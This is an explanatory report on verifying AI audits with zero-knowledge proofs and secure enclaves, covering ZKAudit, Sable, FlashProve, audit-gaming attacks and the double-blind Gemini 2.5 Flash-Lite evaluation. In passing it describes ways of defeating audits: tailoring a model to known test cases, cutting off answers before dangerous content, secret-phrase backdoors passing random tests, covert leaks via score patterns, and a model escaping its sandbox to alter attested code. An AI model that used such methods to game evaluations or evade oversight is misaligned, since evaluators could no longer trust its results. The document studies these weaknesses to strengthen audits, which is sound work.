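*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a protocol that lets an outsider choose the audit question. For example, an artist could find out whether a company had trained a model on her pictures.

The developer first publishes a hash of every training example. Public random numbers then fix the order in which the model sees the examples, because a developer who controls the order can use it to plant hidden behaviour. For each batch, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed data. The developer then publishes a commitment to the final weights.

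The auditor then names a computation to run on the data, the weights or both. For the artist, the computation would compare her picture with every training image and report whether any was too similar. The developer runs it and publishes the answer, along with a proof that the computation used the committed data and weights. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender:

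| Question | Data | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film lower than it should? (to within 5 percentage points) | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyrighted one? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the training were different? | Film ratings, with the model trained twice | $8,456 |

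Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the most expensive of these audits costs 0.07% of an average financial audit of a large American company. That comparison understates the relative cost, because a financial audit covers an entire business, while this audit covered a film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving all of it.

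Like the encrypted X-ray test, ZKAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the architecture, because anyone checking a proof needs to know which calculations the model should have performed.

### Turning a network into equations

To prove a calculation, the developer writes it as a long list of small equations, which the verifier knows, and fills in the numbers, which the verifier does not. Suppose one unit of a network has inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and −4. Its output z should satisfy

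z − (3 × 2 + 5 × (−4)) = 0,

so z is −14. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero. That step is awkward to write as an equation, so the developer instead proves that the pair (−14, 0) appears in a public table of correct inputs and outputs.

Division needs another trick because the proof system works only with whole numbers. If b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, then

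2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39. The correct answer, 3, leaves r = 9, which is allowed. An answer of 4 would need r = −1 and an answer of 2 would need r = 19, so both fail.

A large model produces billions of these equations, too many for the verifier to check one by one. Most provers for large models rely on a shortcut called sumcheck. Suppose the developer has committed to four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. It writes them as a single formula,

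f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy,

which gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then has two rounds:

1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier confirms that this gives 8 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, which add up to 17. It then picks a random x, say 4, where the line gives 12.
2. The developer sends f(4, y), which is −1 + 14y. The verifier confirms that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, −1 and 13, add up to 12. It picks a random y, say 2, where this line gives 27.

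Finally, the developer proves from its commitment that f(4, 2) is 27. If it had falsely claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false line in the first round, such as 8 + 2x. At x = 4 that line gives 16, while the true line gives 12. Two different lines cross at most once, so a point chosen at random from a huge range almost always lands where they differ. The developer then has to keep making false claims until the final check against the commitment fails. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion numbers need about 30 rounds.

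The verifier also learned from the line 8 + x that the first two secret numbers add up to 8, which it should not have learned. A zero-knowledge version has to mask these messages, and some of the fastest systems skip that step.

### Why proving is slower than running

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes the extra overhead to the arithmetic and the amount of data. AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers, but proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A prover must also encode and commit to every intermediate result, which a chip that only runs the model can discard after use. These results often do not fit in memory, so the prover must keep moving them in and out.

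Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proving the computation of a model with 32 billion weights on one text of 16,384 tokens required committing to about 600 billion numbers.

Exact arithmetic also changes the model. On ordinary chips, rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the same prompt can produce slightly different results. Solberg therefore proves a whole-number version of the model, which chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two related models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. An audit score would apply to the whole-number version, so the developer would have to serve that version to its customers.

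### Language models become provable

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, wrote that existing systems stopped at about 13 billion weights. By November that was out of date. The figures below come from Xia and Solberg:

| System | Model | Time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds | Under 0.2 MB |
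| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.023 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 0.009 seconds | 18.8 MB |

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card to produce a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

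FlashProve, built by Anthropic, does hide the weights. Its model is the largest in the table, but the proofs are fast because the model uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token. Anthropic proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but has only tested the program that implements it, so a bug there could still allow a false proof to be accepted.

FlashProve would be fast enough for the audit in the previous section, which has 1,000 prompts of about 250 tokens and answers of 200 tokens. Each prompt and its answer would fit in one 1,024-token window, and at the reported speed a single H100 would process all 1,000 in about 2.6 hours. Long reasoning would not fit in that window. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, so 1,000 texts of that length would take 4.6 days on one card.

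A proof's coverage matters as much as its speed. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. Solberg also points out that an answer cut short passes as a complete one. In a biological weapons audit, a developer could cut off each answer just before the dangerous part. Sable's proof includes the rule for when an answer ends, which prevents this.

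Some methods reduce computation by checking only part of a model's run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B. Its own method commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a random selection for the client to check. But the client also receives some of the weights, which a frontier developer would not accept. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to trust hardware. Where that trust is acceptable, it recommends enclaves, which need less computation.

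A proof also cannot cover an expert's judgement of whether an answer is dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method exists for computations that depend on an outside source, such as human judgement or a laboratory experiment. The paper's solution is for the source to sign its responses. For example, a biologist could sign a verdict on each of the model's answers. The developer could then prove that the published score matched the signed verdicts without showing the public any of the answers, though the public would still have to trust the biologist.

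### Proving how a frontier model was trained

Training is harder to prove than a single answer because it repeats a longer calculation, often millions of times. Xia and colleagues report that their system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning a model with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It works only for fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. In joint training, George and colleagues avoided much of this computation by having participants prove only that agreed conditions were met.

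Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving randomly chosen parts of a frontier training run. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device installed by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines. Without that device, a developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

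The auditor then picks a step at random. The developer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen numbers from the step match both the published hashes and the committed procedure. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance of missing all of them in 4,605 random checks is

0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20.

The protection is much weaker against small changes. If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the same checks miss it 63% of the time.

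The design has two features that ZKAudit lacks. It keeps the architecture secret, although an outsider could still infer the number of layers and the rough size. This works because one public checking program handles any model and reads the architecture as a private input. The developer can also commit in advance to a limit, for example on total computing power, and each proof carries a running total that may not exceed it. A regulator could use this to enforce a computing threshold that now depends on developers' own reports.

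Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable version would take about 36 months and add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Most of that estimate comes from making the training exactly repeatable, and they base this part on a test with a 7-billion-weight model on eight graphics cards. With current software, making one common method of splitting large models across cards repeatable would reduce its communication speed by 64% to 89%.

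They list thirteen open problems and consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the step that works out how to change each weight. They say nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million weights. This claim can only apply to the approximate arithmetic used in real training, since VeriLoRA already proves backpropagation in exact arithmetic for much larger models. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are now central to frontier development. The 36-month estimate is therefore optimistic, even for the simpler models it covers.

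Proving how well the finished model performs is much easier. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that its committed model reaches a claimed score on texts the auditor chooses, so the computation required does not depend on the length of training. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, but that figure covers only some of the operations. Like ZKAudit, zkLLMPoT assumes that the model's architecture is public.

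### A valid proof of a misleading score

A proof system is sound if a cheating developer has almost no chance of proving a false statement. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a sound proof can still produce a worthless audit, because it may prove a true statement other than the one the auditor cares about.

They give the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor requires its model to be at least 95% accurate on a set of test cases. If the insurer sees those cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare training data that lead the model to judge those cases correctly and deny almost all other claims. The insurer then commits to this model and proves, truthfully, that it scored above 95%. A proof of training would not help, because the insurer did train the model correctly on the data it committed to.

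In one experiment, a model scored above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on new cases from the same source. Other models appeared to treat men and women equally in the audit but treated them very differently elsewhere. The attacks worked even when the developer knew only a small part of the test, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect them.

The strongest evidence is for decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. Luck and colleagues have only preliminary results for neural networks. These results offer little reassurance about frontier audits, because a language model can also learn test questions in training, and a developer can train it to refuse them.

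Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data, as their designers suggest. The schemes' cryptography is sound, but for most of them, the designers either do not specify when the developer sees the test or assume that the developer's model or training data can be trusted.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test cases at random. The developer then runs the model on those cases and proves the score. It cannot tailor the model to a test that did not exist when it made the commitment. ZKAudit already has the developer commit before the auditor asks a question, so it resists this attack if the test cases are new, but not if the auditor uses a public benchmark.

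Random sampling also lets the auditor say something about cases outside the test. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t, and the auditor allows a margin of δ for bad luck, so a model passes if its measured error is at most t + δ. With n test cases, the chance that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, this is less than 0.1%. If the limit is 5%, a model passes with a measured error of up to 7%, and the public can be confident that the model's true error is at most 9%.

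Tests of dangerous knowledge are much smaller. For SecureBio's 149 prompts on research that someone could misuse, the same level of confidence requires a margin of 16 percentage points. A model that passed under a 5% limit could then have a true failure rate of 37%. The formula is cautious, and a direct calculation would put the true failure rate below about 4.5% if a model gave no dangerous answers to 149 random prompts. But experts write such prompts by hand, so they are not a random sample. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random either, and a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase would pass almost any random test.

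The remedy also leaves the developer knowing every test prompt after the audit, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next model. Luck and colleagues suggest hiding the prompts with secure multiparty computation, which would bring back the overhead of encrypted testing. For biological risks, writing thousands of new expert questions for every audit could easily cost more than the proofs.

Fresh test cases are easier to produce when a computer can generate them. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), from a group that overlaps with Luck's, combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with a digital coin toss, so that neither side can manipulate the test data. In a simple digital coin toss, the auditor commits to a random number, the developer announces another, and the auditor then reveals its own. The sum of the two numbers determines which test cases to use.

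For 10,000 records with 10 features each and a model of 100 small decision trees, the developer took 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor took 2 seconds to check it. That is fast enough for a bank's lending model. However, random biology questions that test real expertise are much harder to generate than random loan applications.

### Audits after deployment

A developer could pass an audit with one model and sell another. To rule this out, it could prove to each customer that an answer came from the certified weights. Proving every answer would be too expensive, because a proof costs 41 to 50 times as much as running the model, but an auditor could check a random sample. The developer would sign each answer when sending it, before knowing which ones the auditor would pick. Proving one answer in 1,000 at 50 times the normal cost would add about 5% to the developer's computing bill.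 If the developer had used a different model for 1% of its answers, 460 random checks would have a 99% chance of detecting it.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* applies a similar idea to bias. It certifies a model on the data the model receives in use, so the developer has no fixed test to prepare for. But the model is already making decisions about real people by the time it is audited, and an audit at that stage would be too late for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

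*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses models that several organisations have trained under secure multiparty computation. Suppose three banks train a fraud detector this way, and a year later it wrongly blocks a customer's account. An auditor needs the original training data to find out why, but no bank has seen the others' data, so none could tell if another bank supplied altered records. Commitments made during training solve this problem, because the auditor can check that each bank's records are the ones it used at the time.

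Frontier developers do not train their models together in this way, but their auditors will face the same problem after an incident. If a model's answer helped an attacker, investigators will want to know which version produced it and whether that version had passed an audit. The developer can prove this only if it committed to the weights when it released the model and kept a signed record of the model's answers. Both steps take little computation compared with the proof, which the developer needs to produce only if asked.

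## The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer sees every test prompt, and encrypted testing is still too slow for a frontier model. An enclave hides the prompts and runs at almost normal speed, but everyone has to trust the hardware. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has twice helped test language models this way. In 2024 it held a rehearsal with public material. In 2026 outside evaluators used its software to put secret questions to a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

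### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined ran the rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

Each organisation kept its material on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher at either organisation could use the mocks to write the code for the test. The researcher then submitted the code with rules about what data it could use, how it could run and who would get the result. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real model and questions, encrypted, to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher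 and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People accounted for the other 96% or so, so faster chips would have made almost no difference. People would probably take much longer in a real audit, because the reviewers here had little to worry about with five public questions and an old public model.

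Some problems remained. The reviewers could see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. Everything ran in one enclave, whereas large models need many graphics cards working together. The participants also had to handle a lot of technical detail, and some wanted something as simple as a web browser's padlock for secure connections. Most importantly, neither organisation had put anything secret into the enclave, so the rehearsal could not show whether their lawyers and security staff would have allowed them to do so.

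### A secret model and unused prompts

Google DeepMind announced the second test on August 27, 2026, and Trask and colleagues describe it in the accompanying technical report. Google DeepMind supplied the model, and Google Cloud supplied the machine. MLCommons, whose MedPerf platform had already tested medical models in the same kind of enclave, supplied the main set of prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, ran the test and judged the answers. OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

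The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. The full benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*. The reserve prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them worked under strict confidentiality agreements. MLCommons did not share the prompts widely, even with the working groups that had written the benchmark's criteria. Those groups included people from AVERI.

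AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff evaluate them. Google received neither the prompts nor the answers. MLCommons still had to trust AVERI, which handled the prompts in readable form.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute then separately tested the same model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. A general benchmark might miss such content, and a government may have prompts that it cannot give to a foreign company.

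The AVERI test ran on a single virtual machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics card. Google sent the weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. Google does not publish the size of Flash-Lite, but the choice of machine revealed a little about it. The card's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each, or 160 billion at half a byte.

Flash-Lite is the smallest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and was never among the most capable models of its time, so Google and its partners overstate its capability when they call it "frontier class". But its weights were secret, so the evaluation was still a fair test of whether a developer would put confidential weights into an enclave with someone else's code.

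### How the evaluator checks the machine

The chain of trust starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Graphics cards work similarly. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that every H100 has its own private key and that NVIDIA certifies the public one. One aim of physical attacks on enclaves is to extract such a key, which would let the attacker forge the chip's signature.

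A different key protects the data. The processor creates it when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A technician who copied the memory or removed the disk would get only scrambled data.

Encryption does not help if the software inside the enclave gives the data away. An ordinary operating system, for example, lets administrators log in remotely. So each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Suppose that a dishonest operator changed the operating system to allow remote logins:

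| Layer | Expected hash | Hash in the signed report |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4e | 4e |
| Operating system | 91 | c7 |
| PySyft | 2b | 2b |

The firmware recorded c7 before it started the altered operating system. Once running, that system could lie about PySyft, but it could not go back and replace the c7 with 91. (Real hashes are much longer, so that nobody can find a harmful program with the same hash as the approved one.)

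The operator could also reuse an old report from before it tampered with the machine. To prevent this, the evaluator sends a random number that the new report must include. Or the operator could show the evaluator a genuine report from one machine and collect the prompts on another. To prevent that, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public key in its report. The evaluator uses that key to set up the connection, so only the enclave that produced the report can read what the evaluator sends.

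A matching hash shows that the machine is running a particular file, but not what the file does, so the design uses reproducible builds. The developers publish the source code and make sure that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code itself or rely on someone else who has. If a company published harmless source code but ran something different, a single outsider could expose it by rebuilding the software and reporting the mismatch.

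Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal code, because the chip maker keeps the source secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since users already trust the same company to sign the reports. The code is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot prepare a special version for one evaluator. An evaluator can refuse a machine whose code is too old.

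The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts only after all these checks. NVIDIA notes that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and does not slow down individual requests.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with tests of dangerous hacking skills. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. The mechanism they describe would not catch such changes on its own, because it measures software as it loads. They warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its report, and a model that broke out of its sandbox could do the same. To stop such a model, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software throughout the test.

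### Approving code that neither side can fully read

The two millionaires in the example could both read the short program before sending in their bank balances. An audit needs more code, and some of it is secret. Google's code for running the model reveals the architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it scores answers. But if either side runs code that the other has not seen, that code might copy the prompts or the weights and send them out.

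Trask and colleagues' solution relies on even secret code being made up of ordinary operations. Adding two lists of numbers is not a trade secret, although the order in which a model performs thousands of such steps may be. Each side can black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list might include the addition function in PyTorch, a common open-source AI library, but not a function that opens a network connection. The evaluator would not know what the hidden code calculates, but would know that it cannot send the prompts anywhere.

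PySyft shows each side the other's code, with the hidden parts blacked out, and runs the code only if both approve it. The two sides also decide in advance whether one or both will receive the result. Either side can launch and pay for the enclave, but the only extra power this gives it is to switch the machine off. A developer with that power could interrupt a test but could not see whether the test was going badly, and the evaluator would notice repeated interruptions.

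The two sides need different lists of permitted operations. Even an operation as simple as copying a number could let an evaluator's hidden code put the model's weights into the results, which the evaluator receives. Google's hidden code could not send the prompts to Google this way in the pilot, because Google did not receive the answers. If Google had received a score for each prompt, its hidden code could have revealed parts of the prompts by changing the answers, and therefore the scores, in a prearranged pattern.

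Mutual approval also makes it harder for a developer to report only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, in which one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its model and published only the best score. An enclave alone would not prevent this, but an evaluator that must approve every run knows how many there were and can publish the number.

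The pilot did not fully carry out this part of the design. Google's software used some proprietary functions that do not exist in open-source libraries, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, and syft-restrict could not check all of it. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

That exception weakens the main guarantee. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it did not need a network connection to receive prompts. But AVERI could not rule out that the unchecked code could open a network connection. This could expose prompts without Google intending any harm, because commercial server software often sends error reports and usage statistics automatically, and an error report could contain a prompt. The rest of the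 enclave's software would then have to block the report.

An evaluator could hire a trusted firm to inspect the proprietary code under a confidentiality agreement. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing another Google system, Private AI Compute, which processes phone users' data with AI models in Google's data centres. Its ten consultants did not examine the underlying enclave platform or the phone apps. At an assumed $2,000 per day, a similar review would cost $200,000. That would be a lot for one audit, but several evaluators could share the result if Google kept using the same code.

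Rewriting the model's software with open-source functions would be a better long-term solution, because syft-restrict could then check each new version automatically.

### One company in several roles

Attestation works best when different organisations control the machine and check it. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes three parties. The machine produces evidence about its hardware and software, a verifier checks that evidence and signs a verdict, and a third party uses the verdict to decide whether to release its data. The verifier can be Google, Intel or a system that the customer has built. In the pilot, it was Google, which also held several other roles:

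| Role | In the pilot | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the model | Google | None |
| Running the machine | Google | Another cloud company |
| Building the operating system and publishing its expected hashes | Google | Outsiders could check this if they could rebuild the system |
| Checking the hardware's evidence and signing the verdict | Google | Intel or the evaluator |
| Making the chips | Intel and NVIDIA | AMD for the processor |
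| Writing the approval software | OpenMined | Another developer, since PySyft is open source |

Even the last role was not completely separate. Andrew Trask, the technical report's first author, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and all 30 authors belong to organisations that took part.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's services to sign and verify the attestation increases the trust evaluators must place in Google. They also say that outsiders cannot rebuild the operating system. Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce the same file. One possible fix would be to build the system without the signatures, let outsiders compare that version, and add the signatures afterwards.

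In the intended design, Google could read the prompts only with help from a chip maker. Because of these weaknesses, Google could in principle have read them on its own during the pilot, by starting a machine with an altered operating system and issuing a false verdict that the machine had passed. Nothing suggests that it did so, and it would have had to deceive its partners deliberately. But when Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", they overstate what the pilot established, which is that Google could not see them in the normal course of its work.

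According to NCC Group's *Public Report*, Google hired the company in spring 2025 to assess Confidential Space, the enclave service later used in the pilot. The reviewers mainly tested the running system. An outside review like this offers some reassurance because it can find weaknesses that Google overlooked, but it cannot show an evaluator which software is running during an audit a year later.

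The 2024 rehearsal separated roles better in one respect. Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the attestation services, but neither company owned the model or the questions. The evaluator therefore depended more on the developer in the Gemini evaluation, which also involved more sensitive material.

Google already offers its cloud customers an independent verifier, Intel's attestation service. According to Intel, Confidential Space uses Google's own service by default, but customers in regulated industries such as healthcare and finance need "separation of duties" between the company that runs the machines and the one that checks them. Google Cloud lists Intel's service as free for C3 machines, but the pilot used the A3 type, which has an H100. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS reports using Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services on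 early A3 machines, so an independent check of this hardware seems feasible.

An evaluator should insist on that check in any future audit. It would prevent Google from approving its own machine, without requiring the developer to reveal anything more. The evaluator would still need a way to confirm what the operating system does, because Intel can verify a hash without knowing whether the software behind it is safe.

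Google has also opened up more of its software for other customers. Apple uses Google's machines for some of the AI processing in its Private Cloud Compute service, and Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source version of the hosting software. A small non-profit has much less bargaining power than Apple, but a regulator could require similar openness for official audits.

Moving the test to another company's cloud would separate the roles further, but the developer would have to trust an enclave in someone else's data centre with its weights. The pilot did not test whether Google would accept that risk, because the weights never left Google's infrastructure and the enclave mainly protected AVERI's prompts from Google. Developers that already rent machines from an outside cloud company would find this easier, as long as that company has no stake in the result.

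### The missing results

Trask and colleagues do not publish any safety scores, so readers cannot tell how often Flash-Lite gave a dangerous answer, how many prompts AVERI used or whether the Singapore test found weaknesses that the general one missed. MLCommons prohibits anyone from publishing unofficial AILuminate results, which may explain the missing scores, although Trask and colleagues do not say so. The technical report also refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 in another.

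The omission matters because a public audit should produce a score that people can use. The pilot showed that the evaluators could get answers out of the enclave, but it did not show that the results would be published if the answers were embarrassing. The organizers of a later audit should settle the form of publication before the test starts, as MedPerf's experience also suggests.

The human evaluation would be hard to scale up because AVERI's staff read the answers, which is practical for a selection of prompts but not for 24,000. If a grader model ran inside the enclave, only category scores would need to leave it. The evaluator would then have to protect the grader as well as the prompts, and the two models would have to fit on the same hardware or the grader would need another enclave.

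The technical report also gives no timings for the Gemini test. Trask and colleagues write that the system has less than 5% computing overhead, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and report no measurement of their own. The figure is plausible for one H100. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) reports an overhead below 5% for most typical requests, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Phala sells enclave services, but its explanation makes sense. The card itself calculates at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from moving data between the processor and the card. A larger model spends more time calculating for each piece of data it receives, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

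At 5% overhead, a one-hour test would take three minutes longer. Even if the Gemini test's true overhead was several times NVIDIA's figure, the enclave would still be far more practical than encrypted testing, which would take months on one machine even with a small model.

### What the pilot achieved

The pilot still went further than the rehearsal, because Google put secret weights into the enclave and MLCommons allowed AVERI to put in prompts that no model had seen. According to OpenMined, Google's security, legal and engineering teams worked on the arrangement. Trask and colleagues believe that no two organisations had previously used the technology to protect both a proprietary model of this class and a closed benchmark.

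The strongest argument for the method is that it protects against accidental training on the test. Prompts sent through an ordinary API may end up in the developer's logs, and someone assembling training data months later may include those logs without knowing that they contain a test. In the enclave, the prompts were readable only in protected memory, which the machine erased when it shut down. Barring anything the unchecked code did, this left no ordinary log that someone could include by mistake.

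Such accidents seem to be common with public benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. They also cite 2026 research in which contamination raised scores more in larger models. These results give evaluators a reason to avoid the risk, though neither shows that confidential prompts leak through APIs.

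Evaluators can also reuse their prompts, which they can't do after a zero-knowledge audit. AVERI could run the same AILuminate prompts on a later Gemini model and compare the results. Tests on biological weapons need questions written by experts, so reusing those questions could save more money than the enclave costs.

A developer benefits too, because critics cannot dismiss a good score by suggesting that the model had seen the test. But they could still ask whether Google had uploaded the model it offers to customers, because the pilot did not establish this.

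For now, the method is a good replacement for an ordinary API test between organisations that already trust each other to some extent. It is not yet suitable for an audit in which the evaluator suspects the developer of cheating. Its most serious weaknesses have practical solutions that don't require a breakthrough in cryptography. As in 2024, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. They hope that standard software will eventually handle most of the checks and show users an indicator like a browser's padlock. This would be convenient, but the indicator would only be as reliable as the organisations that decide when to display it.

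### Models that need many machines

Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics card, but the largest models need several, and NVIDIA has been extending its enclave technology to support them. The H100 was NVIDIA's first card to support enclaves. The first generally available version of the technology, released after a trial that began in July 2023, worked with a single card. NVIDIA says a later version protects eight H100 or H200 cards in one virtual machine, along with the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers both the cards and the switches.

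A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100 cards have only 640 gigabytes, but eight H200 cards, with 141 gigabytes each, have 1,128, which leaves 128 for the prompts and intermediate results. One enclave machine could therefore already hold some very large models. To improve speed, however, this version does not encrypt the data that travel between the cards, so its security relies more on nobody tampering with the inside of the machine.

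A model with two trillion weights would need at least two such machines. The evaluator would then have to verify 16 graphics cards, 8 switches and the processors, because one compromised part could expose any data passing through it. The machines would also have to check one another's attestations before exchanging data, encrypt the connections between them and prevent the operator from adding an unapproved machine later. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step, along with a way for evaluators to write tests without seeing the model's architecture.

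Encrypted connections can still leak information. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between cards might reveal details of a model. In an audit, the prompts could be at risk too. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the weights used for different tokens may be on different machines. An operator who knows the model and can see how much data each machine receives might infer something about the text without reading it. Sending the same amount of data at regular intervals would hide the pattern but slow the model down.

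It is also uncertain how much encryption would slow down a cluster. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, looked for public measurements and found that most covered only a single card from the H100's generation. The one paper that analysed several cards used emulated drivers. Tinfoil published what it believes are the first measurements for the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA says that encryption on Blackwell cards slows down small pieces of work more than large ones. When a model is spread over several machines, they have to exchange many small messages for every token, so the 5% figure may not hold. An evaluator could reduce the delay by processing many prompts at once.

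Google could avoid NVIDIA's limits by testing Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute covered a protected TPU platform, so some of the necessary technology exists. That system also uses AMD processors with their own enclaves, which would keep one outside chip maker involved. But Google would then make the chips that run the model, as well as own the model, run the cloud and check the machine. Slower hardware from another company would be better for an outside audit.

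## Attestable Audits, and attacks on enclave hardware

In the Gemini evaluation, outsiders had to take the participants' word for what happened inside the enclave. The test also did not establish that Google had uploaded the model its customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a prototype that publishes a signed record of each audit. People who later use the model can check that it is the one in the record.

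### From the audit to the user's answer

An optional first step shrinks the model, because some enclaves have too little memory for the full version. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which rounds the weights to fewer digits and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original.

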